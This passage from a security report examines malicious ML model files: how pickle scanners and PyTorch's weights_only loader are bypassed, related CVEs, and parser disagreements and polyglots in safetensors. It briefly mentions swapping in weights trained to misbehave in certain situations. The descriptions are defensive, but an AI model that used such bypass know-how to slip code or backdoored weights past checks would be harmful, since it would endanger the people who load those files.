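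For zip archives, *ZipDiff* is the closest equivalent, and independent reviewers have reproduced its results. The most useful test for model scanners would combine the two approaches by generating irregular checkpoints and comparing the pickle a scanner extracts with the one `torch.load` extracts. In the ModelScan bug report about two copies of `data.pkl`, the reporter made that comparison by hand for a few files. No public tool appears to do it automatically.

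A developer can also use a fuzzer to keep old faults from returning. Cisco offers pickle-fuzzer as an automated GitHub check that can generate 200 new pickles whenever someone proposes a change to a scanner's code.

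## Does checking inside the loader, or using a simpler format, remove the gap?

If the loader itself refuses dangerous operations as it reaches them, there is no separate parse of the file that could differ from the loader's. In the notation of the first section, S(*f*) = L(*f*). Errors also do less harm, because they stop the load. DITTO also intercepts the loader, but only to scan the file, whereas this kind of check restricts what a real load can do.

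### The restricted unpickler in PyTorch

PyTorch's weights_only setting puts the check inside the loader. When it is on, torch.load reads the pickle with a restricted unpickler instead of Python's own. According to PyTorch's documentation, this unpickler can't import anything while it reads. It can use only functions and classes on an approved list, which covers dictionaries of plain tensors and some simple types.

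Checking inside the loader deals with most of the malicious files in earlier sections. When an archive has two copies of `data.pkl`, PyTorch's zip reader selects one, and the restricted unpickler checks the same copy. A wrong CRC makes no difference, because no other zip reader has to accept the archive. If a stream breaks after the payload, the unpickler reaches the payload's import before the break and blocks the import.

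The restricted unpickler may interpret some odd streams differently from Python's ordinary unpickler. This is harmless here because the ordinary unpickler never receives them.

PyTorch also has a function that lists a checkpoint's unapproved imports without loading it, which means the file is again interpreted in two ways. The function disassembles the pickle statically, so it misses types that the file creates only during loading. In the documentation's example with NumPy data types, a user approves everything on the list and the load still fails. The mismatch only leads to another error message, because the unpickler's own check determines what is allowed.

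### Fickling's hook and SaferPickle

The weights_only setting applies only to torch.load. Fickling can install a hook that replaces Python's pickle functions throughout the program. Trail of Bits describes the hook as a custom unpickler that checks each import during the load and raises an exception if the import isn't on Fickling's allowlist. The list includes only imports that can't run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. The last condition rules out torch.load, which the example file for CVE-2025-1889 called from inside `data.pkl`.

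The hook works only if the program installs it early enough. The PyPI documentation for *Fickling* 0.1.13 advises users to activate the hook before importing torch, NumPy or any other library that uses pickle. This is presumably because a library that already has references to Python's original pickle functions can keep using them.

Fickling also has a function named `always_check_safety`, which seems to work differently. Its sample output includes a warning that the pickle never uses a certain variable again, which requires analysing the rest of the stream. The function therefore appears to scan the pickle just before the load, using Fickling's own imitation of the unpickler, which can still interpret the pickle differently from the real one.

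SaferPickle, an open-source library from two Google engineers, also scans a pickle before loading it. Litvinov and Johnston presented it at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025, together with five new ways to get past Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. According to GitHub's *SaferPickle*, its hook adds a scan to pickle, joblib, dill and similar libraries. The scan first loads the pickle with fake objects to see which modules it would use. For harder cases, it splits the stream into opcodes and compares their text with lists of unsafe, suspicious and safe strings.

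A hook on the pickle functions, such as SaferPickle's, receives the stream after the library has unpacked it, so a disagreement about zip or gzip can't hide the payload from it. But SaferPickle still reads the pickle separately from the unpickler. Applegate and Kellas found streams that Python's opcode splitter and its unpicklers treat differently, and nobody appears to have tested whether any of them get past SaferPickle. Litvinov and Johnston have also added SaferPickle to VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files with many security tools. There it works as an ordinary scanner, because the user loads the file elsewhere.

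### A loading path that escaped weights_only

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that Ji'an Zhou had run code through torch.load even with weights_only on. Their advisory for CVE-2025-32434, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), lists versions 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version. PyTorch introduced weights_only in 1.13, so earlier versions on the list had no such restriction to bypass.

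The advisory doesn't explain the cause. In a comment on the Fedora Linux bug report *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (Hanwate, 2025), Alexander Lent explains that torch.load continued unsafely when given a file in PyTorch's old tar format. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) gives the same cause and names `legacy_load`, the function that reads those files. Neither identifies the unsafe step inside that function.

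In PyTorch 2.6.0's source code, torch.load rejects tar files and TorchScript archives when weights_only is on. It would otherwise pass TorchScript archives to a different loading function that doesn't apply the restriction.

CVE-2025-32434 wasn't a parser differential, because only one program read the file, and the restriction failed on one of that program's obsolete loading paths. A check inside the loader therefore protects only the paths it covers. PyTorch's developers could look for other uncovered paths by tracing calls from torch.load to the unpickler, as Liu and colleagues did for five libraries, although this would miss any path that runs code without pickle.

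### Faults in the restricted unpickler

Even on the normal path, the restricted unpickler can have bugs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a defect that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with weights_only on. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.10.0. At the end of January 2026, the record listed no known exploitation.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives two causes. The unpickler applied SETITEM, the opcode that adds an entry to a dictionary, to objects that weren't dictionaries. It also accepted files in which the stated number of elements in a storage didn't match the data in the archive. The second cause is another contradiction between two records in a file, but here it gave a single program the wrong figure for how much memory it could use.

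PyTorch's documentation says that memory corruption may still be possible with weights_only. It also says that weights_only doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading the program, and that a successful load can produce objects that cause trouble later. For example, a tensor of indices might point outside the array that the user's code applies it to.

Pradhan and colleagues report that their ShadowPickle attack also evades the restricted unpickler, by means other than a parsing disagreement.

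### Harmless models that weights_only refuses

A user can load a model despite a scanner's false alarm, but if the loader refuses a harmless model, the user can't load it and has a strong reason to turn the check off.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, estimated how often weights_only would refuse models on Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only as pickles and compared the imports in each with weights_only's default list. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that weights_only would refuse. These 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The refusals would come from only 36 functions and classes, many of them in major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

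Some libraries, including Flair and NeMo, respond by turning the setting off for their users. Flair, a text-processing library, does this because its models need imports outside PyTorch's list. One Flair model, ner-english-fast, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scan marks some of its imports as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to review both the model and Flair's source code to establish that it was harmless. People who load a model through either library may never see the setting, and they depend on a scanner just as they did before PyTorch changed its default.

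PyTorch's developers also recommend turning the check off in some cases. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement of the new default, mikaylagawarecki told users to do so for files that contain a whole saved module instead of only its weights. The error message for a refused file suggests turning it off if the user trusts the source. In version 2.6.0, this suggestion appears even when the refused import comes from a module that PyTorch specifically blocks, so users get much the same advice whether the file is malicious or harmless.

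A company can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to turn on `weights_only` for every call to `torch.load`, including calls where a library explicitly turns it off. This would presumably stop many Flair and NeMo models from loading, and it wouldn't affect pickles that a program loads directly through Joblib or NumPy.

### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, tries to refuse fewer harmless models by using a separate list of allowed classes and functions for each library. It builds each list in advance by analysing the library's source code to find the classes its models contain, the classes of their attributes, and the functions needed to rebuild them. It then replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the list during loading. A Flair model can therefore use what Flair needs without those permissions extending to models from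 other libraries. PickleBall loaded ner-english-fast without manual changes.

The PickleBall evaluation used 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic, and 252 harmless ones from Hugging Face. None of the malicious models ran its payload. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and refused the other 51. The weights_only unpickler loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. Loading through PickleBall took about 2.6% longer.

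The refusal rate might be lower for the models people usually download. weights_only must have refused more than a fifth of this sample, but only 15.4% of the popular repositories had any model that it would refuse. A lower average still doesn't help someone who needs one of the refused models. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way.

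### The layout of a safetensors file

A format that can't describe function calls needs no list of permitted ones. Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 for this purpose. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that it stores only weights and one JSON object of metadata. JSON is a common text format for structured data. A safetensors file has three parts:

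| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header length | An eight-byte number that gives the size of the header |
| Header | JSON text with the name, number type, shape, start and end of each tensor |
| Data | The numbers of all the tensors, one tensor after another |

Suppose the first tensor has two rows and three columns of four-byte numbers. It takes up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, so the header should give 0 as its start and 24 as its end, and the next tensor should start at 24. Hugging Face's library checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended and that its length matches its shape and number type.

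A program that misreads the header will load the wrong numbers or stop with an error. The file can't make it call a function, because the format has no equivalent of STACK_GLOBAL or REDUCE. S(*f*) and L(*f*) may still differ, but neither contains an operation that could carry a payload.

A memory bug in the library could still let an attacker run code. Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, which prevents most such bugs outside sections marked "unsafe". A 2023 security review found no unsafe sections in the core library and very few in the code that connects it to Python.

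Using JSON doesn't by itself make a format safe. Digregorio (2025) reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities in model-sharing tools, each of which let an attacker run code, and warns against trusting formats such as JSON when they describe whole model objects. JSON text can name a function as easily as a pickle can, and the danger depends on whether the loader calls it.

### Two disagreements in safetensors

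Trail of Bits carried out the 2023 review for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasises that the review found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. That is encouraging, but two consultants did the work in one week, and they warn that their list of defects isn't complete. The list does include two ways programs could read the same safetensors file differently.

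One involved polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format. The library didn't check that the last tensor ended at the end of the file, so anyone could append a second file in another format. The researchers made safetensors files that were also valid as Keras models, zip archives, PDFs or TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. Their report is a PDF that is also a zip archive containing the four examples. The library now rejects files with extra data after the last tensor.

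The other involved a header with the same tensor name twice. The JSON standard doesn't specify what a parser should do with a repeated name, and parsers differ:

| JSON parser | What it does with a repeated name |
|---|---|
| serde, used in Hugging Face's library | Rejects the header |
| Python's built-in parser | Keeps the last entry |
| buger/jsonparser, for the Go language | Keeps the first entry |

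An independent safetensors reader, pysafetensors, relied on parsers that accept repeated names. An attacker could therefore make a file that loads as one set of tensors in one program and a completely different set in another, much like the zip archive with two copies of `data.pkl`. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended a specification that forbids repeated names and, in the long term, a binary header without JSON. Hugging Face improved the documentation, which helps people who write new readers but doesn't change existing readers.

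Compatibility is also why Hugging Face's developers resolved only nine of the ten findings. They briefly followed a recommendation to refuse tensors with no elements, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors.

### Converting old files, and loading the wrong weights

Converting a pickle to safetensors requires loading the pickle first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion tool called torch.load with weights_only off, so a malicious file could run its payload on the computer doing the conversion. The developers added a warning and a confirmation prompt. A clean safetensors file doesn't show that the conversion was harmless, so anyone who converts files from strangers should turn weights_only on or use a sandbox.

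After conversion, the main danger from a parser disagreement is that two programs load different weights from the same file. A company could test one model and deploy another that behaves differently, perhaps because an attacker trained it to misbehave in certain situations. That could do serious harm, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the computer that loads the file. The company can also detect the switch by comparing the tensors the two programs load.

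Code can still run if a program treats a polyglot as another format. The check for extra data ensures that every byte after the header belongs to a tensor, but it doesn't verify that those bytes are sensible weights, so it probably doesn't prevent every polyglot.

Many repositories also keep their old pickles. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues' figure of 9.3% is much lower partly because they looked only at repositories created since July 2025. Kellas and colleagues also identified formats by file extension, which can overcount pickles. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors models had 1.70 billion downloads a month. The safetensors copy protects users only if their software loads it instead of the pickle.
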